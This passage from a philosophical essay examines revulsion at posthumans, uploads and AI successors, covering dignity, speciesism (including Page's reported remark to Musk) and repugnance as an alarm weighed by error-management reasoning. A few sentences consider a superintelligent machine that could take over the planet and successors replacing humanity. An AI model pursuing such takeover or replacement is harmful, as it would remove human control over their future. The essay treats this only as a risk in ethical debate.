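Experiments could provide better evidence of what bothers people. Suppose people read about a girl with an extraordinary memory, and the story varies only in how she got it: an accident of birth, her parents' choice, or a mistake at the clinic. If Habermas is right about what bothers people, they should object to the parents' choice much more than to the mistake, since the mistake wasn't part of anyone's plan for her. If they object equally to both, they are probably reacting to the alteration itself. If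 Sandel is right, people should be more uneasy about parents who wanted control than about parents who accepted the procedure reluctantly. To test Kass's view, researchers could vary whether an upload will eventually die, and see whether people are more comfortable with one that will. They would need participants who had never read these writers, and would have to record the participants' verdicts on new cases before asking for reasons.

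Nobody yet knows how many people who recoil from these futures do so for reasons like the philosophers', because the existing studies didn't ask about begetting, mortality or the right to be the author of one's life. They offer only hints. People approve of implants for treatment more than for enhancement, as Sandel would expect, but Eriksson and colleagues' survey suggests that much of the difference arises because treatment seems more beneficial, an explanation that doesn't require a theory of giftedness. The scientist in Laakasuo and colleagues' story uploads himself, so people who condemn him can't be objecting that somebody else designed him. Some of them may share Kass's view of the body, since those who scored higher on purity condemned him more.

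## Posthuman dignity and the charge of speciesism

Kass, Sandel, Habermas and Fukuyama offer reasons for not making posthumans, but say much less about how people should regard one who already exists. Even if revulsion is a useful warning before posthumans exist, it could lead people to treat them cruelly afterward. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom argues that a posthuman could have dignity, and that ordinary humans could respect it without losing any of their own.

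### Two kinds of dignity

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "dignity". The first is moral status, which means that a being's interests count for its own sake and that it has an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The second is excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. A torturer has little dignity in the second sense but keeps it in the first, so nobody may torture him in return.

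Kass's warnings are mostly about excellence. He predicts that people who had fully mastered their own nature would be drugged, mediocre and without deep longings, and that "Promethean man will become a contented cow". Bostrom answers that the people of *Brave New World*, one of Kass's favourite examples, are not posthuman. They live about as long as we do, and their rulers have deliberately stunted most of their minds, so Huxley was describing the opposite of enhancement. Bostrom thinks posthumans might reach greater moral excellence than any human has. He admits that some people might degrade themselves, but argues that people already waste their lives and we do not usually take away everyone's freedom for that reason.

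This shows only that an admirable posthuman is possible, while Kass was predicting what would happen. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticises Bostrom's use of Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher who tried to describe dignity as people experience it. According to the commentary, Kolnai gave many warnings against just the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines, and Bostrom does not confront them.

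Bostrom says that dignity lies in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". He suggests that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, because we read, telephone each other, buy our food in supermarkets and live three times as long, yet we have not lost our moral status. The comparison works well for enhanced people, who would still obviously think and feel, but it cannot show that an AI has moral status, because the hunter-gatherer could see that we bleed and complain much as he does.

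Fukuyama bases equal rights on his Factor X and thinks it dangerous to abandon the idea that only humans have dignity. Bostrom takes him to fear that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced would then lose some of their standing. He replies that this fear treats the moral circle as an oval whose shape can change but whose area stays fixed. Western societies extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people, and nobody else had to lose status. Bostrom would extend it again to anyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

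Bostrom is right that people can respect newcomers without having less respect for others, but sharing political power leaves each person with less of it. When women won the vote, each man's share of the vote fell by about half. That was fair, but an upload might be able to make a million copies of herself in an afternoon, and if every copy could vote, together they would outvote a city. A society could respect every copy and still have to change how it counts votes.

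Humans might also have a lower status than their successors. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes imaginary chimpanzees that technology has given the autonomy and practical reason of adult humans. If those capacities are the basis of human rights, these chimpanzees have such rights too, whatever their species. This raises the worry that beings as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would have rights that we lack. But on the article's definition, a being's status rises only when it becomes due a new type of consideration. A brilliant AI might need to be treated differently from humans, for example by being given more electricity, without being due a new type of consideration. It is hard to say what a higher type would be, though this may only show the limits of our imagination, since a chimpanzee could not have described freedom of speech.

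Bostrom suspects that hostility to posthumans also leads bioconservatives to judge enhancement by a double standard. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might later feel programmed, yet people treat a similar worry about genes as a serious objection. He thinks people who oppose a modest change because it may one day lead to posthumans should state their hostility to posthumans as a premise, so that others can ask whether it is anything more than prejudice.

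### What Page reportedly called Musk

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous by using it to defend animals. The best-known use of the charge to defend machines is a remark that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly made to Elon Musk.

Musk gave his version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk placed the conversation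 in 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of the insult.

Earlier accounts disagree about the date. Fortune (2023) and Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* follow Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times report that places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, at a resort in the Napa Valley. The two men may have argued more than once.

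The two accounts are not independent, because Isaacson had talked to Musk about the falling-out and the testimony is Musk's own. Neither Roytburg nor The Indian Express reports any comment from Page. Musk also had an interest in telling the story well, because he was presenting himself to the jury as the founder who had worried about humanity. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding what Page had said. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, attributes to Page the view that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution, which would fit the insult. Page probably did use the word, but his reported indifference to human extinction is less certain, and Musk's sentence is not reliable enough to treat as a quotation.

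### Comparing successors with another race

An insult is not yet an argument. Applied to revulsion at successors, the charge needs four premises.

1. Moral status depends on properties such as being able to feel, to reason and to plan a life. It does not depend on a being's species or on what the being is made of.
2. Some successors would have these properties at least as fully as humans do.
3. Someone who recoils from such beings because of their kind, and counts their interests for less, is doing what a racist does to people of another race.
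4. Racial revulsion deserves no weight in deciding how to treat anyone.

It follows that revulsion at successors as a kind deserves no weight in deciding how to treat them. Someone could accept this and still think that nobody should build any.

Hardly anyone in this debate would dispute the fourth premise. The second is true of enhanced people, who would be at least as able to feel and reason as their parents. It is uncertain for uploads and AI systems, and Stewart (2024) denies it in *The human biological advantage over AI*. He argues that pain, fear and love involve the whole body through a central nervous system, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system. He thinks machines might understand suffering in the abstract but could never know what it is like, so humans should keep the lead however capable machines become.

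If Stewart is right, a person who recoils from rule by machines is not like a racist, because the machines really would lack what racists falsely said their victims lacked. But he reaches this conclusion by describing the racing heart and widened pupils of human fear and assuming that nothing could feel fear in any other way. He also quotes with approval the principle that what matters about a creature is whether it can experience pleasure or pain. So he accepts something close to the first premise, and he would owe moral consideration to a machine that did suffer.

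The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* lists four of his claims: speciesism need not be a mere prejudice, most people are not speciesists, their beliefs are closer to a view he calls modal personism, and that view might be true.

Singer relies on the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet presents Kagan's criticism of this principle as a dilemma. On one reading the principle has counterexamples, and on the other it assumes what Singer set out to prove. The dilemma can be illustrated with two meanings of "similar". If it means only "equally strong", a murderer's wish for a comfortable bed counts as much as his victim's, which many people would deny. If it means "alike in every way that matters morally", nobody can object to the principle,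 but a speciesist can accept it and still think that species matters morally.

Kagan argues that most people are not speciesists, partly because nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. In Kagan's view, people give extra weight to persons, roughly beings who are rational and self-aware. Modal personism also gives extra weight to beings who could have been persons, such as a human born with severe brain damage. *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015) raises a difficulty for this addition. A person can survive brain damage, but it is much less clear that a person could ever have come into existence with an organism that lacked the genes for a suitable brain. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion that a speciesist need not be prejudiced, but uses a different argument because many philosophers found his unsatisfactory.

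Kagan also suggests that a being's interests may count for more if the typical adults of its species are persons. In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer points out that natural law philosophers have commonly defended this view and that others have criticised it at length.

None of this justifies looking down on successors. Modal personism could justify caring more about a brain-damaged child than about a pig, but it could not justify caring less about an uploaded schoolteacher if she still thinks and knows who she is, because she would be a person. Superman is an easy case because he looks like a handsome American and is on our side, so people's affection for him is weak evidence of how they would treat a person who looked like a metal box.

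### Power and nonexistence

One objection to the third premise, the comparison with racism, is that successors might rule us. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes, predict that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as savages "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that humans might attack first. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. He expects many overlapping degrees of enhancement instead of two hostile camps, and he notes that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already enslave the shortest 10 percent but do not.

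He makes an exception for a being that could take over the planet alone or with a few allies, such as a superintelligent machine. Its maker would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations and make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. It would be wrong to demand such assurances from a family of another race who want to move in next door. So even a defender of posthuman dignity accepts that the comparison with race fails for beings with that much power.

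Racists have also often said that they feared domination. Their fear was baseless or grossly exaggerated, so people who fear successors need evidence of the danger to distinguish their case. Even a well-founded fear justifies only precautions. Captors may lock up a dangerous soldier, but they may not torture him or decide that his pain does not count.

The other objection is that successors do not exist. A racist's victims are real people with homes and jobs to lose, whereas nobody is worse off if engineers never build a particular AI. This is a good reply to anyone who says that humanity owes it to possible machines to create them, but it is a weaker defense of revulsion itself. Prejudices formed in advance would remain when the machines arrived, as the earlier example of unborn mixed-race grandchildren suggests. The objection also fails for uploading and merger, where the candidates are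 already alive. A law against uploading might be justified, but it would restrict existing people, who could ask for the reason.

### Williams's aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the comparison with racism altogether. He agrees with Singer that humans have no special importance to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. In his view, humans are important to us, and our special concern for them need not express anything more. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to save them without first asking how rational or self-aware each one is.

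Williams's position is more defensible than a claim of superiority. Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) tells Musk not to panic about AI because "We're a superior species". Someone who relies on that claim would have to side with a superior machine if engineers built one, whereas Williams would not.

But racists also say "he's one of us." Williams answers that racists, once they had to justify themselves, seldom relied on race alone. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which would at least have been relevant if it had been true. People who say "it's a human being" do not give further reasons of this kind, and Williams thinks they do not need any. He adds that Singer's preferred properties, such as rationality and self-awareness, are no better supported. If these properties matter because we value them, then so do human beings,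 whom we also value. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again assumes that the universe has a point of view.

Williams also says that the only question we face about other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask for or understand reasons. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or black people is already prejudiced. Williams takes this contrast as a sign that favouring humans over animals differs from racism. The contrast would not hold for successors, since an upload or an advanced AI could ask for a justification and argue with the answer. Williams saw that such beings would raise a new problem, and he ends the essay by imagining two groups of alien visitors.

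The first alien visitors Williams imagines are kind but revolting. Their faces, if they are faces, seethe with what look like worms. They wish us well and want to live quite closely with us. Williams expects philosophers to say that the aliens' benevolence is morally significant and their looks are not. He then asks what we should do if their disgustingness is unforgettable, or if they want to make the whole world more disgusting by peaceful means.

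The second visitors are fairly good-looking, and just as benevolent and reasonable. They have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Williams imagines humans dividing into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under the slogan "Defend humanity". He thinks the slogan appeals to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have but never needed to spell out because no other creature could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

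Williams separates the aliens' looks from their rule, which makes it possible to see what disgust contributes. The worm-faced visitors threaten nobody's freedom. If humans cannot bear to share a house with them, the two groups can agree not to attack each other and live apart, an outcome Williams mentions. Their disgust gives humans a reason to keep their distance, but it does not justify harming the visitors or thinking that their pain matters less. The handsome managers disgust nobody, yet the case for resisting them is much stronger. Most people's objection to AI rule is probably closer to the objection to the managers, and it would still apply if the machines were beautiful.

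The case against the managers, like the Pope's objection to rule by whoever is most capable, may not depend on their being aliens, since it would apply to human conquerors too. Species loyalty adds something to the argument only at the end of the essay, where Williams supposes that wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He asks, "Which side are you on?" and does not see how the collaborators could be sure that their reluctance was anything better than another prejudice.

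### Savulescu's reply

A white supremacist can ask the same question as Williams. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) calls the critique by Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours enhancement, the most thorough attack on Williams. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), which also defends Williams, reports several of Savulescu's objections. Savulescu thinks Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on a disputable theory of reasons.

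The objection that preferring humans resembles racism is strong. Williams's contrast between the two depends on racists having offered false reasons for their preference. But a racist could admit that black people were his equals in every respect and say only that he was loyal to whites. This would hardly make him a better man, yet his preference would then have the same structure as the preference for humans that Williams finds innocent.

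The complaint about arbitrariness is weaker. People don't choose their species, but they don't choose their parents either, and we don't call a daughter prejudiced for visiting her own father in hospital rather than someone else's. Savulescu's side therefore needs a way to tell acceptable unchosen ties from unacceptable ones. One suggestion, in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, is that relationships or friendship might justify loyalty. That would explain the hospital visit, but most humans have never met each other, and someone who talks to an AI every day may have more of a relationship with it than with a stranger in another country.

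Savulescu disputes the theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects in some way with what already motivates her. The theory suits Williams, because most humans already care specially about humans and need no external justification for doing so. But it also implies that a racist whom nothing could motivate to change would have no reason to change, which many philosophers take as evidence that the theory is false.

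Williams acknowledges that people who appeal to group loyalty have often used coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and violence. He also observes that many critically minded people distrust such loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. If they are right, human solidarity deserves suspicion while humans own and control the machines, and would deserve more sympathy if the machines took charge.

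### Panickssery's family

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, defends partiality without relying on Williams's theory. She concedes that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She simply prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She objects to successionists because they tell people to give up this preference altogether.

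The family example proves less than she wants, because killing or sterilising people wrongs them no matter who replaces them. A fairer test would leave out the violence and suppose that everyone now alive will have a long and happy life, and that the only choice is whether human grandchildren or equally happy machines come afterwards. Someone who still wants grandchildren has the preference Panickssery describes.

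She accepts very gradual improvement of humans, provided that each generation endorses and descends from the one before, as happened when our ape ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She allows that uploading her family might be fine, if the uploads were accurate and truly lived their lives. So she objects to replacement by something unrelated, and she could still count an uploaded mother as family.

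Panickssery calls her preference hardwired. One commenter replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and rightly work to suppress it. Another answered that some inherited drives undermine everything else a person wants, while others are harmless to keep. The first commenter was not persuaded, because reserving room for humans might mean excluding many happy machines. The first commenter is right that biology alone justifies nothing, but Panickssery's preference doesn't need a biological justification, any more than a man's love for his children does. She does have to show that acting on it would be fair to others.

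She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, and hopes everyone can agree on a right to prefer one's own. A sentient AI could claim the same right. Partiality would then permit each side to defend itself without settling which should give way. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and so was he in striking it down. That may be all one can say about a fight to the death, but it gives little guidance to two peoples who have to share a planet.

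### What the charge reaches

Suppose someone says that the thought of a world full of uploads disgusts him. He might mean that uploads do not matter, that he cares more about his own people, or that he wants humanity to go on. The same disgust could accompany any of these, but the charge of speciesism applies to them very differently.

The charge of speciesism applies in full to someone who thinks an upload's pain counts for nothing because she is an upload. It does not apply in the same way to someone who thinks she feels no pain because she is not conscious. That is a belief about the facts, and if it were false, the person holding it would resemble a surgeon who wrongly thinks the anaesthetic has worked. But Williams points out that racists' false beliefs about their victims helped to keep a system going. A company that made money by running uploads day and night would have a similar motive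 for believing that they felt nothing, and others should examine its reasons with that in mind.

People may, within limits, care more about their own without being speciesist. A father may buy his daughter a violin although other children have none, but he may not steal one from another child or favour her when judging a music competition. Similarly, someone may give his money and his evenings to human causes without wronging any machine. He is open to the charge of speciesism if he lets a trivial human interest outweigh a terrible injury to a successor, or if he favours humans in a role that requires impartiality, such as judge. His own people may also include successors. If the son accepts that the voice on the telephone is his mother's, partiality gives him a reason to put her ahead of human strangers.

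The charge of speciesism has little force against the wish for humanity to continue. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking less of people who speak English. Racial nationalists express a similar wish about their own group, but marriage between races ends neither line, because the children descend from both. If unrelated machines replaced humans, there would be no such children. The wish can still lead someone to do wrong, such as by enslaving sentient machines to fulfil it, but the wrong would then be the enslavement, as it would be if he did the same to preserve Welsh.

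People who want humanity to continue also have to decide what would count as its survival. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors, and complains that some writers promise to prevent "human extinction" when they care only about the final kind. Panickssery would apparently accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if it happened slowly enough, through descendants whom each generation welcomed, but she rejects a sudden replacement by machines even if they were better than us. Someone else might want the species itself to survive, including human bodies. Neither position requires believing that a successor's interests matter less than a human's.

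An interviewer could separate the son's attitudes by asking what he would allow. If he would stop a technician from tormenting an upload he had never met for fun, he grants that uploads have moral status, even if they disgust him. If he would let it happen, the interviewer should ask whether he thinks that nobody is suffering or that the suffering is of a kind that doesn't matter.

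## Repugnance as a warning of real risks

Someone can believe that uploads deserve every right humans have and still recoil from becoming one. Their repugnance may then be about danger rather than moral status. The strongest secular defence of repugnance is that a feeling can sum up information about danger that the person cannot list. This defence does not depend on religion or a fixed human nature. It is also easier to test than Kass's claim that repugnance expresses wisdom beyond reason, because it treats repugnance as a kind of hunch, and psychologists know a fair amount about when hunches are right.

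### Learned alarms

*What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) borrows an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fairly inexperienced nurse was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable. The baby was lethargic, and her temperature had dropped but was still normal. A more experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny", with mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was in the early stage of an infection that would probably have killed her. The experienced nurse had judged many babies before and learned from tests which were ill. This had taught her to combine the signs without necessarily being able to state a rule.

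Allman and Woodward also describe a gambling experiment in which players draw cards from several decks, some of which contain big prizes but lose money overall. Players' skin responses show an aversion to these decks before they consciously decide to avoid them. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, lack this response, and some keep drawing from the bad decks even after they realise they are losing. But the aversion may not precede conscious knowledge by as much as this suggests. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004, most could say which decks were better by the time they began to favour them.

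Moral intuitions could work in a similar way. Some American commentators dismissed the sexual humiliation of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, as "fraternity pranks". Allman and Woodward argue that officials who had let themselves feel revulsion at such methods would have been more likely to notice how degrading the methods were. Those officials might also have foreseen that the abuse would spread beyond the cases they meant to authorise.

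People who lack such feelings can miss what is at stake. Researchers showed a woman with early damage to her frontal lobes a film in which a concentration camp survivor recalled promising two other boys that they would all stick together. When one boy began to limp, German soldiers shot him, and his two friends were too scared to protest. The woman thought the survivor felt pain, anger and sadness, but unlike most people, she did not mention guilt or shame. She mildly approved of what he had done, saying, "Either three people would die, or just one." Her verdict may be right, but she reached it without considering the promise or the friendship.

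Railton's *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) supports this view with research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly and keeps updating its evaluations, rather than responding to situations in fixed ways. If so, the schoolteacher's son may be recoiling from her upload because it resembles things he has learned to fear, even if he can't name them. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) replies that some intuitions that feel like a moral duty may merely reflect the limits of emotional learning. So even if the son's feeling is learned, he may have learned the wrong thing.

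### What the son might be afraid of

One danger is that the upload is not conscious. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider treats it as an open question whether silicon can support experience. She suggests putting chips into parts of the brain that underlie consciousness and asking patients whether anything has gone missing. The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic. In *The Singularity* (2010), he considers replacing neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job. If the patient's experience disappeared, it must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while she went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. He finds both implausible. Schneider's test would not settle the matter for Moravec's patient, because the surgeon tunes each program until it sends out the same signals as the tissue. The patient would therefore say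 that nothing was missing whether or not she was still conscious.

Even a conscious upload might be a copy of someone who has died. Suppose a machine scans the schoolteacher without hurting her and a program wakes up with her memories. She is still sitting in the chair, so it is hard to believe she has moved into the computer. If a technician then kills her, it is equally hard to see how her death could turn the program into her. Schneider takes such cases to show that uploading would probably make a duplicate. Chalmers takes the worry seriously but thinks replacing the brain gradually gives a much better chance of survival.

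A whole civilisation could carry on without anyone experiencing it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how competition might cause this. If unconscious programs did the work more cheaply than conscious minds, firms that used them would grow and the others would fail. Factories, research and trade might flourish in a world he compares to a Disneyland with no children. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, and the programs might still talk as if they enjoyed their work.

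Somebody could own a conscious upload. A company could save a schoolteacher's mind at nine on a Monday morning, when she is rested and willing to work. It could run a thousand copies to mark essays, delete them at six, and start again the next day from the saved file. Each copy would remember agreeing to a single day's work. This matters only if the copies can feel, so the same upload can't face both this danger and the danger that nobody is conscious. But someone who doesn't know which kind of upload engineers would produce can reasonably fear both.

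People might also permanently lose values or control. A merged mind whose software made it stop caring about privacy would not want its privacy back. If whoever controlled the software changed everyone gradually, there might be nobody left who both noticed the loss and could reverse it. Ordinary political mistakes are usually less final, because the people who live with them still want to correct them.

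### The price of a false alarm

A warning can be useful even if none of these dangers is likely. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a stick for a snake and is briefly frightened, when the opposite mistake could be fatal. People who can't be sure what they are looking at do better by often making the less harmful mistake. Biologists and psychologists call this error management, or the smoke-detector principle.

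Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, supposes that running from a noise uses 100 calories, that a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, and that running always prevents the attack. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms even though the system is working normally. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, since louder or closer noises would more often come from a lion.

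The same reasoning applies to a warning about technology. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what we give up by heeding a warning about something harmless. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, which is the additional harm we suffer by ignoring a warning that was right. Heeding the warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. So it is better to heed the warning when

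p > F / (F + M).

If M is 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent when F is 1, about 33 per cent when F is 50, and 50 per cent when F is 100. (In Nesse's example, F is 100 and M is 9,900, which again gives a threshold of 1 per cent. M is 9,900 because a person who fails to run saves the effort of running.) So how cautious we should be depends heavily on the value of what we would give up.

Suppose a healthy woman of forty expects to live another forty years. If she uploads and it kills her, she loses those forty years. If it would have worked and she puts it off for a year, we can assume she loses a benefit worth one year of life. She should therefore wait if she thinks the chance that it would kill her is above 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent, so even a weak suspicion is a good reason to wait. The schoolteacher has a month to live, and a successful upload would give her twenty more years. She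 loses 240 months if she wrongly refuses and one month if she wrongly accepts, so she should refuse only if she is more than 99 per cent sure that the operation would kill her.

These figures include only the years of each woman's own life. If a failed upload might leave thousands of copies in somebody's possession, the schoolteacher's M could be enormous and her threshold could fall below the younger woman's. Both women might feel the same revulsion, and neither could tell from it which calculation applies to her.

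If Kelly is right about disgust, evolution tuned it to a world in which a false alarm usually meant losing no more than a meal. Refusing an operation that would have saved one's life is a far greater loss, so someone who is as cautious about uploading as about old meat is underestimating the harm a false alarm can do. Johnson and colleagues expect the best policy to shift from "better safe than sorry" towards "nothing ventured, nothing gained" as the possible benefits grow.

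The value of a response also depends on how much protection it gives. Nesse gives a more general rule in *What's Your Law?* (2004), that a defence is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm by more than the burden it imposes. If running saved people from only half of lion attacks, the threshold in his example would double to 2 per cent. Similarly, a national ban on uploading would be worth less if patients and clinics moved abroad.

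Nesse compares his rule to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because so much would be at stake if he existed. The comparison points to a difficulty, because if M is the permanent loss of everything humans value, the threshold is so close to zero that any disgust would justify a ban. But transhumanists think a ban could deprive us of a future far better than the present, which would make F enormous too. The threshold depends on the ratio between F and M, and nobody has a good estimate of that ratio.

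Johnson and colleagues also distinguish a biased belief from a cautious policy. Someone can look both ways before every crossing without believing that a car is coming. Error management can justify caution about uploading in the same way, but it doesn't support Kass's stronger claim that people who feel repugnance are perceiving a violation. It in fact weakens that claim, because an alarm that goes off readily, on the grounds that false alarms do little harm, is less likely to be right on any particular occasion.

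### Where hunches can be trusted

The formula requires a value for p, and we cannot get one from the strength of a feeling. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree about intuition, name two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. Nurses and fire commanders can meet both conditions. A stock trader who picks shares by instinct cannot, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen.

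Long-range forecasts about society fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They also warn that feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and they kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself by checking their tongues with unwashed fingers. An upload's own report that the operation had worked would be no more reliable than the doctor's hunches.

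Feeling certain about the revulsion doesn't make it more reliable either. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he was convinced he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he was just as confident in the next one. He and Klein conclude that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. People also often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. The son may think he is judging whether his mother survived when he is judging how much the operation looked like a killing.

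Nobody has any experience of uploads, and Allman and Woodward say that their defence of intuition does not extend to science-fiction cases, where nobody could have learned from real examples. They also exclude cases that assume away what normally happens, such as a captured terrorist who will reveal the location of a bomb if and only if someone tortures him. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects that even when intuitions come from sophisticated learning, philosophers must still give reasons for trusting them.

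A defender of repugnance can reply that uploading is new but some of its parts are familiar. Allman and Woodward allow for learning by analogy. Few of their readers have been tortured, for example, but everyone has known pain and humiliation. People also have long experience of employers who exploit workers and rulers who won't leave. The son's unease about a company that stores his mother's mind could draw on all of that. He has learned less about copies, since he has never met a duplicate of anyone. And he has had no feedback on his judgments about consciousness, because he has never talked with somebody and later found out that they weren't conscious.

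Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise". For example, auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. If repugnance at uploading is uneven in the same way, it is most trustworthy about the dangers of ownership and control. But people also find those dangers easiest to put into words, so the son least needs a feeling to warn him about them.

### Whether the revulsion follows the danger

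If repugnance at uploading is a response to real dangers, it should grow stronger as the dangers increase. The existing experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues hardly tested this, because in every version the scientist woke up and nobody owned or copied him. The version that moved his mind into a chimpanzee comes closest. A living brain can obviously support experience, so anyone who worried that the computer was unconscious should have preferred the chimpanzee. Participants showed no detectable preference, but the groups were small and the chimpanzee raises other worries, such as what happened to its own mind.

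In those studies, Finns who were more anxious about death approved of the upload slightly more, by about 0.15 points for each point of anxiety, although the link faded once the researchers took disgust into account. If people were sensing that the scientist dies, one might expect those most afraid of dying to recoil the most. But they may have both sensed a danger and hoped for an escape, and one average can't separate the two. In both library studies, people who cared more about preventing harm approved of the upload less, by about a quarter of a point for each point on the scale. The American and student samples showed no such link, and Laakasuo and colleagues think the earlier results were probably flukes.

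People can also reject one technology more strongly than another that they consider riskier. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people were much less likely to describe a posthumous AI version of oneself as risky than to describe merging with AI to think better that way, yet they rated the AI version as less acceptable. Their objection was apparently not mainly to a danger they could name. They may have sensed one they couldn't name, but the survey doesn't indicate what it was.

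It is harder to find out whether the revulsion would vanish if the dangers did. A researcher can tell participants that the upload is conscious, is the same person and belongs to nobody, but they may not believe it, just as many did not believe that incest would do Julie and Mark no harm. Allman and Woodward add that reactions learned from real cases carry over into imaginary ones, and that people can't subtract the part that no longer applies because they don't know what produced the reaction. So even if the revulsion persisted after every danger was removed, it could still have come from learning about danger.

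This explanation protects the defence but limits how far revulsion can guide decisions. Suppose one clinic lets patients own the computers they run on and stop the process at any point, while another keeps a copy of every patient and rents the copies out. If people recoil equally from both, their revulsion can't help a patient choose between them or a legislature decide which to allow. A better experiment would describe the two clinics to different groups and see whether the second repelled people more. It would have to measure revulsion separately from disapproval, since someone can disapprove of a rental contract without feeling revulsion.

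### Whether a list would do instead

Allman and Woodward give a reason to heed the feeling even though all the dangers in this argument can be stated in words. They argue that people facing a complicated problem tend to consider a few aspects and neglect the rest, and that moral theories encourage this. A feeling can draw attention to something the theory left out. They compare the feeling to an alarm bell and, like Midgley, treat it as the start of an inquiry.

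On the alarm-bell view, people should deliberate more once they have felt repugnance, so the view doesn't depend on people choosing better without deliberation. A stronger view would be that people should trust such feelings over deliberation when a problem has many parts. McConnell and Kennett describe an experiment in which people who thought carefully about which of five artworks to choose were more likely to regret their choice than people whom the experimenters had distracted. But when Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication of similar research in 2015, they found no advantage for distraction.

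A hunch can be useful before anyone can list the cues behind it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses who could tell that premature babies had infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but by taking them through particular cases, the researchers found a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor reasoning from adult medicine could have missed them. Later researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and used them to train beginners.

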